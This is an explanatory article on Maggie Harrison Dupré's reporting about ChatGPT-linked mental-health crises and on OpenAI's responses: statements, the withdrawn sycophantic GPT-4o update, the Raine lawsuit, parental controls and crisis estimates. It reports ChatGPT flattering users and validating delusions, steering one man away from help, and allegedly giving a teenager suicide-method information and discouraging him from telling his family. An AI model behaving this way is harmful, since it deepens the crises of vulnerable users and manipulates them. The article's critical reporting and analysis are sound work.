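# Maggie Harrison Dupré on OpenAI's response to ChatGPT mental-health crises and lawsuits

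## Dupré's June 2025 reports and OpenAI's first answers

The American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. By the spring of 2025, about 500 million people were using it each week, and relatives of some heavy users had begun to give similar accounts of breakdowns. They said the users had long talks with the chatbot about philosophy, religion or physics and came to believe they had a mission or had woken a conscious machine before breaking down. Journalists began calling this "ChatGPT psychosis" or "AI psychosis". These terms, which are not diagnoses, refer to delusions or breaks with reality that develop or worsen during heavy chatbot use.

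Maggie Harrison Dupré, a senior staff writer at the technology news site Futurism, published two investigations of mental-health crises involving ChatGPT in June 2025. OpenAI first responded to her and other reporters with written statements and hired a psychiatrist. It later changed ChatGPT, then estimated how many users were in crisis and, as families sued, defended itself in court.

Several Futurism writers covered the subject. The index page for Futurism's *AI psychosis* coverage credits Dupré with both June investigations and a later story about a support group. Noor Al-Sibai wrote the follow-up *ChatGPT Is Telling People With Psychiatric Problems to Go Off Their Meds* (2025). Frank Landymore wrote the articles on the psychiatrist, on OpenAI's repeated statement and on its August admission. The label predates Dupré's investigations, since Victor Tangermann's *ChatGPT Users Are Developing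 Bizarre Delusions* had already relayed a Rolling Stone report about "ChatGPT-induced psychosis".

### The two investigations

For the first article, Futurism's *People Are Becoming Obsessed with ChatGPT and Spiraling Into Severe Delusions* (2025), Dupré interviewed spouses, former spouses, siblings, parents and friends. A mother of two said her ex-husband called the chatbot "Mama" and posted about being the messiah of a new AI religion. Another woman said her sister had kept schizophrenia under control with medication for years, then stopped taking it after announcing that ChatGPT had told her she did not have the illness.

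Some families supplied screenshots. In one exchange, ChatGPT told a man that the FBI was targeting him and that he could read redacted CIA files with his mind, and it steered him away from mental health support. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford, read the conversations and said the chatbot was "incredibly sycophantic" and was making the delusions worse. Ragy Girgis, an expert on psychosis at Columbia University, also reviewed ChatGPT's responses. "You do not feed into their ideas," he told Dupré. "That is wrong."

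Dupré asked OpenAI whether it knew that people were having breakdowns while talking to ChatGPT, whether it had changed the chatbot's responses, and whether it would go on letting people use ChatGPT as a therapist. OpenAI answered none of these questions directly. It described ChatGPT as a "factual, neutral, and safety-minded" general-purpose tool, and said it had built in safeguards and was still improving them.

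The second article, Futurism's *People Are Being Involuntarily Committed, Jailed After Spiraling Into "ChatGPT Psychosis"* (2025), published on June 28, reported graver outcomes. One woman's husband had started using ChatGPT about 12 weeks earlier for a permaculture and construction project. She said he had no history of mania or psychosis. He came to believe he had created a sentient AI, stopped sleeping, lost his job and was committed to a psychiatric facility against his will. A man in his early 40s, also with no history of mental illness, told Dupré about a ten-day descent that began when he used ChatGPT to help with office paperwork. By the end he was trying to speak "backwards through time" to a police officer. He then had a moment of clarity and agreed to go to hospital.

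Other people in the article had existing diagnoses. Friends of a woman with bipolar disorder said she had stopped her medication and now claimed to heal by touch. A man with schizophrenia formed a romantic attachment to Microsoft's Copilot, which runs on OpenAI's technology, and stopped his medication too. He spent several weeks in jail after police arrested him for a non-violent offence. His is the only jailing the article describes in any detail, and he was using Copilot rather than ChatGPT.

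Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, who specialises in psychosis, reviewed details of the cases and some of the conversations. He concluded that these people, including those with no history of serious mental illness, appeared to have a form of delusional psychosis. He thought the popular term was accurate and emphasised "the delusional part". He had seen similar cases in his own practice.

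### What such cases can show

The chat logs are the strongest part of this evidence because they record ChatGPT's replies to a person in obvious trouble. Readers can see that the replies encouraged the delusion without relying on a relative's memory. However, families chose which screenshots to hand over, so the logs are not a representative sample of ChatGPT's behaviour.

It is much harder to tell whether the person would have fallen ill anyway. Someone entering a manic episode may well stay up all night typing to a chatbot, so heavy use can be an early symptom as well as a possible cause. Dupré raised this in her first article and judged that the answer was "likely somewhere in between". One of her interviewees said of a former partner that ChatGPT "wasn't the only factor" but had sped things up. Pierre's opinion is about what these people had and does not establish what caused it. As far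 as Dupré reports, he worked from case details and transcripts without examining anyone.

The cases also don't show how common such crises are. Futurism asked readers for such stories, and people whose relatives used ChatGPT without trouble had no reason to write in. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, Pierre considers serious cases rare and more likely in people with earlier mental health problems, though possible in people without them. In September 2025, Dupré told John Moe, host of the podcast *Depresh Mode*, that she had spent many hours on thousands of pages of transcripts but had no figure for how many people were affected. Her cases went back to 2023, and she had seen them grow more severe after April 2025, when an update let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations.

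Experiments with scripted users provide some of the missing evidence. A Stanford team, whose lead author Jared Moore spoke to Dupré, tested ChatGPT and several commercial therapy chatbots and found that all of them failed to distinguish consistently between delusion and reality. When a researcher wrote as a person who believed he was dead, ChatGPT offered a "safe space" to explore the feeling. Columbia Magazine reported that when Columbia researchers gave delusional prompts to versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, the chatbots responded suitably about half the time and just as often praised the delusion or gave advice on acting on it. Because the users were scripted, illness in the user cannot explain these results, and the replies in Dupré's screenshots were evidently not isolated. Scripted tests cannot measure how such replies affect a real person over weeks.

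### Sycophancy and the update OpenAI withdrew

Sycophancy, the word Vasan used, is the technical term for a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter the user, even when the user is wrong or unwell. It comes from training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a model first learns from examples of good answers and then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it generates answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. If the signals based on users' preferences weigh too heavily, the model learns to please users.

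That happened in April 2025 with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. Most of 2025's complaints are about this model. An update that reached all users on April 25 added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had held sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered people and also ended up "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". OpenAI adjusted the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began a full rollback the next day. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

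OpenAI had some warning before it released the update. Its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It went with the users' approval and later called this "the wrong call". *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes a more specific warning. According to its sources, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the update too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the concern stayed in Slack and never entered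 the formal review, but the Times account leaves OpenAI with less of an excuse.

The rollback also fixed less than it seemed to. It returned users to a version from late March, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count the March version among them. The dates in Dupré's reporting fit this. The husband with the permaculture project began using ChatGPT by around early April, and his crisis continued long after OpenAI withdrew the update, which had been live for only a few days.

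Dupré told Moe that she sees sycophancy as one of several harmful design features, along with ChatGPT's humanlike manner and its expanded memory. OpenAI had seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Moore hypothesizes that chatbots are agreeable because this keeps people subscribed and supplies the company with data. A model's makers can change how far it goes along with a delusion. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports that in a later test, Grok and Gemini encouraged the simulated user's delusions, while a newer ChatGPT model and Anthropic's Claude held back.

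### OpenAI's reply of June 28

OpenAI gave Dupré an eight-sentence statement for her second article. The company began by saying that people were forming "connections or bonds" with ChatGPT and that it had to treat this with care. In the next two sentences, which would soon become familiar, OpenAI said that the stakes are higher because ChatGPT can feel "more responsive and personal than prior technologies", especially to vulnerable people, and that it was working to better understand and reduce the ways ChatGPT "might unintentionally reinforce or amplify existing, negative behavior". The word "existing" implies that the user's problems came before the chatbot, but Dupré had just described people with no known history of mental illness.

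The fifth sentence contained the only concrete safeguard. OpenAI said it designs its models to encourage users who bring up self-harm or suicide to seek help from professionals or loved ones, and in some cases to show them crisis hotlines. It named no equivalent for delusions, the article's main subject. In the remaining three sentences, OpenAI said it was following up on early studies with the MIT Media Lab and developing ways to measure ChatGPT's emotional effects, and that it would keep updating its models with what it learned.

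In addition to its statement, OpenAI told Dupré that it was consulting mental health experts and had hired a full-time clinical psychiatrist to study its products' effects on users. It also pointed her to remarks Altman had made at a New York Times event that week. When people in crisis talk to ChatGPT, he said, "we try to suggest that they get help from professionals", and when a conversation heads down a rabbit hole, "we try to cut them off" or suggest another way of thinking. The logs Dupré had read showed ChatGPT doing the opposite. Altman was more candid in a remark quoted by The Independent, apparently from the same appearance, when he said of users on the edge of a psychotic break that "we haven't yet figured out how a warning gets through."

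Dupré also asked OpenAI what people should do if someone they love has a breakdown after using ChatGPT, which was probably her most useful question for the families. OpenAI had no response. A mother in the first article had already tried to reach the company through the app about her son's crisis and told Dupré she never heard back.

### The psychiatrist

Landymore wrote a separate article, *OpenAI Says It's Hired a Forensic Psychiatrist*, about the hire reported in Dupré's story. He added that the new employee had a background in forensic psychiatry, the branch that deals with legal questions. He thought it unclear how large a role the psychiatrist would have or whether OpenAI would heed the advice, and he noted that AI companies often warn about their technology without slowing down. His suspicion of the industry is reasonable, but he had no evidence about this particular job.

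In September, Dupré told Moe that releasing a human-like product to the whole public and then bringing in a forensic psychiatrist seemed "very after-the-fact". Researchers have known for decades that people attribute understanding to even very simple chatbots.

OpenAI gave Futurism neither the psychiatrist's name nor a start date, so it is unclear exactly when it made the hire. The psychiatrist may be Declan Grabb. *AI in Clinical Mental Health*, OpenAI's notice for an online panel on June 6, introduces him as a member of its Safety Systems team with a background in forensic psychiatry. His work there focuses on the mental health effects of language models. However, the notice gives no year and does not identify him as the psychiatrist OpenAI had mentioned to Dupré. In a later announcement with the American Psychological Association, OpenAI quotes Dr. Sara Johansen as its head of mental health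 and well-being product policy. It is unclear whether her post grew out of the 2025 hire, or whether the psychiatrist ever had a say over what OpenAI released.

### One statement, six stories

In July, Landymore's *OpenAI Is Giving Exactly the Same Copy-Pasted Response Every Time* compared the company's replies to six articles. The New York Times had written about Eugene Torres, who became convinced that he lived in a simulation. Rolling Stone had covered the death of Alex Taylor, a Florida man with serious mental illness whom police killed after he fell in love with a ChatGPT persona. Vox had examined the risks for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The Wall Street Journal had written about Jacob Irwin, who went to hospital three times after ChatGPT endorsed his theory of faster-than-light travel. Dupré wrote the other two articles, the June 28 investigation and the story on the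 support group.

All six articles carried OpenAI's stock statement, which consists of two sentences, one containing "more responsive and personal" and the other "reinforce or amplify". The only difference in wording that Landymore found was the word "better" before "understand", which appears in four of the replies but not in those to the Times and the Journal. His charge of copying is accurate for those two sentences.

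It is less reliable as a description of everything the company said. Landymore quoted two of the eight sentences that Dupré received on June 28, and OpenAI had sent an entirely different statement for Dupré's article earlier that month. Newspapers trim statements, so the other outlets may also have received more than they printed. That would not necessarily help OpenAI, because the fuller statements may have been stock as well. In August, Psychiatric Times' *OpenAI Finally Admits ChatGPT Causes Psychiatric Harm* (2025) quoted the sentences about "deepening our research into the emotional impact of AI" from a trade magazine's report, not from Futurism.

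OpenAI used the same paragraph to respond about a man's death and for a feature on compulsive reassurance-seeking. The cases were so different that the paragraph could not address what had gone wrong in either. This is a stronger criticism than the repetition alone, which does not prove indifference, because companies often send one agreed text to every reporter.

### The August admission and the March warnings

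On August 4, 2025, OpenAI conceded in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that GPT-4o had in some instances fallen "short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". The company called such instances rare but gave no number. The post also repeated, with light edits, the stock sentence about AI feeling more responsive and personal than earlier technologies. Some weeks later, the parents of the teenager Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death.

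The Psychiatric Times headline overstates this. OpenAI admitted that its model had missed signs of illness, but not that it had caused any. The August wording is a little cautious, since a chatbot that assures a man the FBI is after him has done more than overlook a symptom. The company's May 2 post-mortem on the withdrawn update had gone further, acknowledging that a model could validate doubts and reinforce negative emotions.

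On the day of the admission, ChatGPT began interrupting long sessions with a pop-up asking whether it was a good time for a break, above two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI also said that it had worked with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries on ways to grade long conversations, was developing tools to detect distress, and was convening an advisory group on mental health and youth development. Landymore, in *OpenAI Admits ChatGPT Missed Signs of Delusions in Users*, compared the reminders to the "gamble responsibly" line in betting advertisements. Dupré likened them to Netflix asking whether you want to keep watching, and pointed out that a user can just say no and carry on. Someone who believes he is saving the world seems unlikely to stop for a pop-up, though the reminders might do more for people who simply spend too long with the chatbot.

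The idea had come up inside OpenAI before. In late 2024 its safety researchers and a team at MIT analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes, though this correlation may arise because lonely people use chatbots more. The results went online in March 2025, and the safety researchers told the Times that one idea from the study was to nudge people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough, and that the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team. OpenAI did not pursue the suggestion for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had fared.

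Also in March, Altman and other executives received a series of strange emails from people who wrote that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the emails and asked a few lieutenants to look into them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the Times that the emails "got it on our radar" as behaviour the company had not seen before.

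OpenAI's leaders knew of the pattern about three months before Dupré asked whether they were aware of it, a question the company did not answer. The leaders do not seem to have known the pattern's scale. The company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but nobody was then looking for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

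## Parental controls and other changes after the Adam Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on August 26. Their wrongful-death suit also accuses OpenAI of defective design, failure to warn and unfair business practices. Most of the people in Dupré's June articles were adults with delusions, but OpenAI's most visible changes after the suit concerned teenagers and self-harm.

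### What the parents allege

According to the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon confiding in it about anxiety and suicidal thoughts. His parents allege that GPT-4o gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from letting his family find out. They blame its memory, humanlike manner and sycophancy, all features Dupré has also criticised.

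The complaint draws on Adam's chat logs and on scores from OpenAI's moderation software, which rates messages for harmful content. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that the parents count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. They say the software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to over 20 a week by April. An image Adam uploaded on his last night, which his parents consider an unmistakable sign of danger, scored 0%.

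The 1,275 mentions of suicide are weaker evidence than they seem, because a reply urging someone to call a suicide hotline also counts as a mention. The flags are more damaging because, if the parents' figures are right, OpenAI's own software detected the danger hundreds of times, yet nothing ended the conversations or alerted an adult.

The parents argue that OpenAI could have intervened, since ChatGPT already blocks requests for copyrighted text. In their example, ChatGPT declines to supply the full text of a book, but the user can still send another message. This suggests OpenAI could have imposed firm refusals, but not that it had a working way to end a chat.

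Besides damages, the Raines want the court to order eight changes:

- mandatory age verification
- parental consent and parental controls for all minors
- an automatic end to conversations about self-harm or suicide methods
- mandatory reports to parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts
- refusals of questions about methods that users cannot get around
- prominent warnings about psychological dependency
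- no marketing to minors without safety disclosures
- quarterly audits by an independent monitor

Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that the family "wants this to never happen again to anybody else." OpenAI offered its "deepest sympathies" when Fortune (2025) asked for comment, and it is contesting the suit.

### The alleged loosening of the self-harm rules

In their *First Amended Complaint*, dated October 22, 2025, the family added the more serious accusation that OpenAI had weakened its rules on self-harm twice before Adam died. Under guidelines from July 2022, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse requests for self-harm content with a reply such as "I can't answer that." On May 8, 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, its rulebook for model behavior. Under the new rules, ChatGPT was supposed to give users in distress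 space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and not "change or quit the conversation".

A revision on February 12, 2025 left suicide and self-harm off the list of disallowed content and put them under a heading about taking "extra care in risky situations". The family says Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

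The rules quoted in the complaint support a narrower charge than the one the family makes. The 2022 guidelines covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, but did not obviously ban every conversation about suicidal feelings. The February 2025 version still barred ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm. OpenAI says it has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with empathy. If so, its practice had moved away from flat refusal long before the May 2024 rules.

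The timing also doesn't prove that the February revision caused Adam's use, because he was already confiding in ChatGPT the previous autumn. The family's best point is the instruction not to quit the conversation, which kept ChatGPT talking to people in crisis, and OpenAI has since conceded that its safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on.

### From the August post to the October council

OpenAI made that concession in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the day the parents sued. *Helping people when they need it most* said that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long exchanges. ChatGPT might first point to a suicide hotline but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. OpenAI also admitted that its blocking software sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. The Raines' lawyers cite tests in which GPT-4o scored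 100% on refusing self-harm instructions when asked single questions but 73.5% in longer dialogues, which is consistent with the first admission.

The post did not name Adam, mentioning only "recent heartbreaking cases". It addressed delusions more concretely than the stock statement had. OpenAI described a user who has not slept for two nights and says he is invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might treat this as play and reinforce it by asking curious questions. OpenAI said it was working on an update to GPT-5, ChatGPT's new default model, that would explain the danger of sleep deprivation and tell him to rest.

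OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on September 2, set out a plan for the next 120 days. The company promised to route sensitive conversations to different models and to release parental controls within a month. It also described an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, which would advise it alongside a network of more than 250 physicians. OpenAI released the controls on September 29 and introduced the eight-member council in October. Later that month, it described an update that included the routing.

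OpenAI says it had begun work on family features and the council earlier in 2025. This is plausible for the council, since the company had announced an advisory group on August 4. OpenAI first promised parental controls on the day of the lawsuit, and the family's lawyers say it introduced them hastily because of the public backlash. The suit may well have sped up work already under way, but OpenAI has published nothing that would settle the matter.

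### How the parental controls work

To set up parental controls, a parent invites a teenager by email or text message to link their accounts, or the teenager invites the parent. The teenager must be at least 13, and the controls work only once both have agreed to the link. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) says that linking automatically reduces graphic content, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. Only the parent can switch this protection off.

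Parents can also set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off voice mode, image generation and memory through their own accounts. Another setting keeps the teenager's conversations out of OpenAI's training data. Turning off memory is most relevant to the Raine complaint, which accuses OpenAI of using stored personal details to deepen Adam's dependence.

Software looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm. When it finds some, a small team of trained people reviews the situation. If the reviewers see acute distress, OpenAI alerts the parents by email, text message and phone notification, unless they have opted out. Thurrott notes that parents can't read the chats, and OpenAI says it shares only the information parents need to protect the teenager.

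In August 2025, OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. By late September, it was working out when to contact emergency services if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and it could not reach the parents.

The parental controls can fail at each stage. Many parents will never link an account. Adam's parents would have had to do so while he still seemed to be using ChatGPT for homework. A teenager can unlink at any time. OpenAI notifies the parent when this happens, but the alerts then stop. A teenager who gives a false age or opens a second account avoids the controls, at least until OpenAI's software recognises them as a minor. The family's lawyers cite a Washington Post reporter who got around the controls within minutes.

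The alerts also depend on the software detecting a problem. If it misses a message, as the Raines say it did with Adam's last image, the reviewers never see it. OpenAI acknowledges that there will be false alarms and says it would rather alert a parent unnecessarily than stay silent. When it launched the controls, it gave no target for how quickly reviewers would act.

### Routing

OpenAI's software already switched automatically between fast chat models and slower reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Under the September plan, it would send conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, even if the user had chosen another model. OpenAI says that in its tests, reasoning models follow safety rules more consistently and are harder to manipulate. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health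 concerns* lists routing among the changes in OpenAI's October 2025 update.

Unlike parental controls, routing can help adults and requires no setup. It could switch someone attached to GPT-4o to a more careful model when the risk is greatest. However, it works only if the software recognises distress, and a person with a grandiose delusion may sound delighted. In OpenAI's own example, a driver who feels invincible shows no obvious distress.

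### Objections from lawyers, clinicians and users

The Raines' lawyers called the new measures cosmetic. They argued that OpenAI should have restored flat refusals, that optional controls shift responsibility to parents, and that GPT-4o was still available to minors. OpenAI had conceded in September that a determined person could get around its guardrails. It presented parental controls as a stopgap while it built a system to predict users' ages. In February 2026, it asked people to reserve judgment on all the mental-health lawsuits, saying that first filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

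The amended complaint incorrectly states that the controls do not alert parents when a child discusses self-harm. OpenAI had announced such alerts more than three weeks earlier, though the announcement does not establish how well they work.

The lawyers also complained that none of the council's eight members specialised in suicide prevention or acute mental-health care. OpenAI had described the council's fields as youth development, mental health and human-computer interaction. The physicians OpenAI consults on mental-health conversations include psychiatrists and could fill this gap, but OpenAI has not explained how much say they or the council have over a release, saying only that it remains responsible for its own decisions.

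Clinicians had made a simpler proposal in an open letter on September 17, 2025, which the amended complaint quotes. They wanted ChatGPT to respond to any suicidal statement by immediately telling the user that it is not human, that it cannot give the support they need, and that they should contact someone they trust or a crisis line. OpenAI says it already trains ChatGPT to direct people to professional help and to 988, the American crisis line, or to the Samaritans in Britain. That training covers the referral but not the admission that a chatbot cannot help. The clinicians' proposal is also milder than what the Raines want, because it would not end the conversation.

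Shelby Rowe, a suicide-prevention expert quoted in eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death*, doubted that AI could recognise psychological distress well enough to respond appropriately, and said human moderation would raise privacy concerns. In OpenAI's alert system, software flags possible emergencies and people check them. Human review should reduce false alarms, but reviewers cannot catch a crisis the software misses, and strangers read some very private conversations.

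Many adult users were angry about privacy after OpenAI disclosed in its August 26 post that human reviewers might report threats against other people to the police. Dupré's colleague Al-Sibai collected their reactions in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. Some feared that armed officers would make a mental-health crisis worse, and others expected the monitoring to expand. Al-Sibai noted that Altman had recently argued that ChatGPT conversations should have the same sort of privacy as conversations with a therapist or lawyer. OpenAI had not answered her questions when the article appeared.

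Other adults disliked the restrictions themselves. In an October 14, 2025 post, reproduced in the amended complaint, Altman acknowledged that caution had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable" for many people without mental-health problems. He wrote that OpenAI had now "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax the restrictions in most cases. He also promised a version that would behave more like GPT-4o for those who wanted it. The Raines' lawyers replied that OpenAI had mitigated nothing. Altman's assurance was premature, since he offered no data in the post and OpenAI had admitted seven weeks earlier that its safeguards could fail in long conversations.

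### Trusted Contact

OpenAI had first suggested emergency contacts for adults in its August 26 post. It promised the feature "soon" in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published on February 27, and began releasing it on May 7. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how the feature works. An adult user names another adult, who has a week to accept. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then decide whether to send the contact a short message, which gives the general reason for concern but no chat details. OpenAI aims to complete the review within an hour.

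Arthur Evans, the chief executive of the American Psychological Association, supported the idea because social connection protects people in distress. The warning also gives users a chance to reach out first. But users can remove their contact at any time, and someone already in crisis is unlikely to enrol.

Trusted Contact would have done little for most of the families Dupré interviewed in June 2025. The feature covers self-harm, and OpenAI describes no alert that would tell relatives when a user stops sleeping, stops taking medication or believes he has created a sentient machine.

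OpenAI has also tried to help ChatGPT recognise risks that emerge gradually by giving it short safety summaries as context. OpenAI reports that, in its own tests, the summaries improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. The summaries address the weakness OpenAI admitted in August 2025 more directly than parental controls do.

### ChatGPT for Teens and the test of its alerts

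In July 2026, OpenAI extended parental notices beyond self-harm. The company would also notify parents with linked accounts if their child broke its rules on violence, according to *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (Moon, 2026).

OpenAI made a larger change on August 18, when *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* announced a separate version of ChatGPT with stronger protections. OpenAI automatically places users in it if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its age-prediction system estimates that they are under 18. In 2025, the company had said it would apply teen settings whenever it was unsure of someone's age. Automatic placement closes part of the gap left by unlinked accounts, because a teenager gets the content protections even if no parent has done anything. The child-safety experts interviewed in *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT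 for Teens* (Bonifacic, 2026) thought OpenAI should first prove that it could be trusted.

An outside test by the Youth AI Safety Institute soon gave them more reason for doubt. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families. The nonprofit had advised OpenAI on the parental controls, and one of its directors had called them "a good starting point". The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT’s new parental controls* (2025) even says the two developed the controls together. The institute therefore had no obvious bias against OpenAI.

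The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated on October 7, 2026, covers more than 4,000 prompts that testers sent before and after the launch. ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay. But testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts and received no parental alerts. The institute rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and called on OpenAI to stop marketing it.

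Geoffrey Fowler, who works with the institute, describes the tests in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026). A tester posing as a 13-year-old talked for 15 minutes about harming herself without triggering an alert. Testers on other accounts continued for 30 minutes and then an hour, also without an alert. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports two alerts over a larger set of prompts, so the system sometimes works. OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts.

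Tests on new accounts can't show what would happen after months of conversation, when the software has more information about the user. But families start with new accounts when they set up the controls. The testers' statements were explicit, and parents can't rely on an alert system that misses such statements.

### The court orders compared with the changes

The table sets the eight orders the Raines requested against what OpenAI had announced by late 2026.

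| Order sought | What OpenAI introduced |
|---|---|
| Mandatory age verification | Age prediction, with automatic teen settings |
| Parental consent and controls for all minors | Optional controls for families that link accounts |
| Automatic end to self-harm conversations | Routing and crisis resources, but no announced automatic ending |
| Mandatory reports to parents about suicidal thoughts | Alerts to linked parents if reviewers see acute distress |
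| Refusals that users cannot get around | Training to refuse, which OpenAI admits can weaken in long chats |
| Prominent warnings about dependency | Break reminders, but no such warning announced |
| No marketing to minors without safety disclosures | A resource page for parents and a teen version that OpenAI promotes as safer |
| Quarterly independent audits | None announced |

OpenAI came closest to meeting the lawsuit's demands on parental controls and reports to parents, but both still depend on linked accounts. It took a different approach to self-harm conversations, trying to make ChatGPT's replies safer instead of ending the chat. There is a reasonable case for this, since a person who is cut off may not call anyone else, but it relies more on safeguards that have failed before.

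The other changes are hard to judge without audits. The Youth AI Safety Institute could test ChatGPT only from the outside, using fictional teenagers. OpenAI's announcements of the controls and Trusted Contact do not include how many real alerts OpenAI has sent, how long they took or how many emergencies it missed. An independent monitor could ask for those figures.

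## OpenAI's estimate of how many users are in crisis each week

In September 2025, Dupré had no figure for how many people were affected. OpenAI published its first estimates on October 27 in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). They cover possible psychosis or mania, possible suicidal planning, and emotional reliance (OpenAI's term for attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations).

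OpenAI published only percentages. The numbers of people below are those percentages multiplied by 800 million, the number of weekly ChatGPT users Altman had cited earlier that month.

| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
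| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

OpenAI's suicide percentage for users covers explicit indicators of potential planning or intent, while its percentage for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. OpenAI did not say what percentage of users show any of these signs, but the number is presumably larger than 1.2 million.

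The rows also overlap, because one person can show signs of more than one problem. The number of people across all three rows could be between 1.2 million, with complete overlap, and 2.96 million, with none.

### Two totals that went wrong

Landymore, in *OpenAI Data Finds Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users Might Be Suffering*, wrote that 2.4 million people were confiding in ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, but 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million. He credited Wired with calculating the 560,000 figure, and his 2.4 million probably came from Wired too. According to a sentence that a reader copied into a forum thread about the article, Wired first reported that "about 2.4 million more" people were possibly expressing suicidal thoughts or putting ChatGPT ahead of loved ones, school or work. Wired separated these two categories on October 28, and its *OpenAI Says Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT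 Users May Show Signs* (2025) now gives 1.2 million for each, with a note explaining the change. Landymore seems to have taken the combined number as a count of suicidal users.

Dupré made a smaller slip in November, when she wrote in *ChatGPT's Dark Side Encouraged Wave of Suicides, Grieving Families Say* that "millions of people, every week" were using ChatGPT in ways that suggested they were likely in crisis. She cited only the psychosis and suicide percentages. Those give 1.76 million people if nobody falls into both groups and 1.2 million if everyone in the smaller group is also in the larger one, so "more than a million" would have been accurate. Adding emotional reliance could push the total past two million, but many people would hesitate to call attachment to a chatbot a crisis. "Likely" is also stronger than OpenAI's "possible signs".

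### How OpenAI looks for people in crisis

OpenAI uses written guides, which it calls taxonomies, to describe the signs of a sensitive conversation and the replies it does and does not want from ChatGPT. The mental-health taxonomy covers psychosis and mania as well as milder signs, such as an isolated delusion. The emotional-reliance taxonomy is meant to distinguish healthy use from an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of the rest of someone's life. OpenAI asks outside clinicians to review its definitions, then uses the taxonomies to train the model and measure how well it behaves.

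Outsiders know much less about how OpenAI applies these definitions to hundreds of millions of people. The company told Wired that it can take a user's chat history into account. If someone who has never discussed science suddenly claims a Nobel-worthy discovery, that could point to a delusion. But The Observer's *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that even members of OpenAI's well-being council do not know how the company arrived at the psychosis figure.

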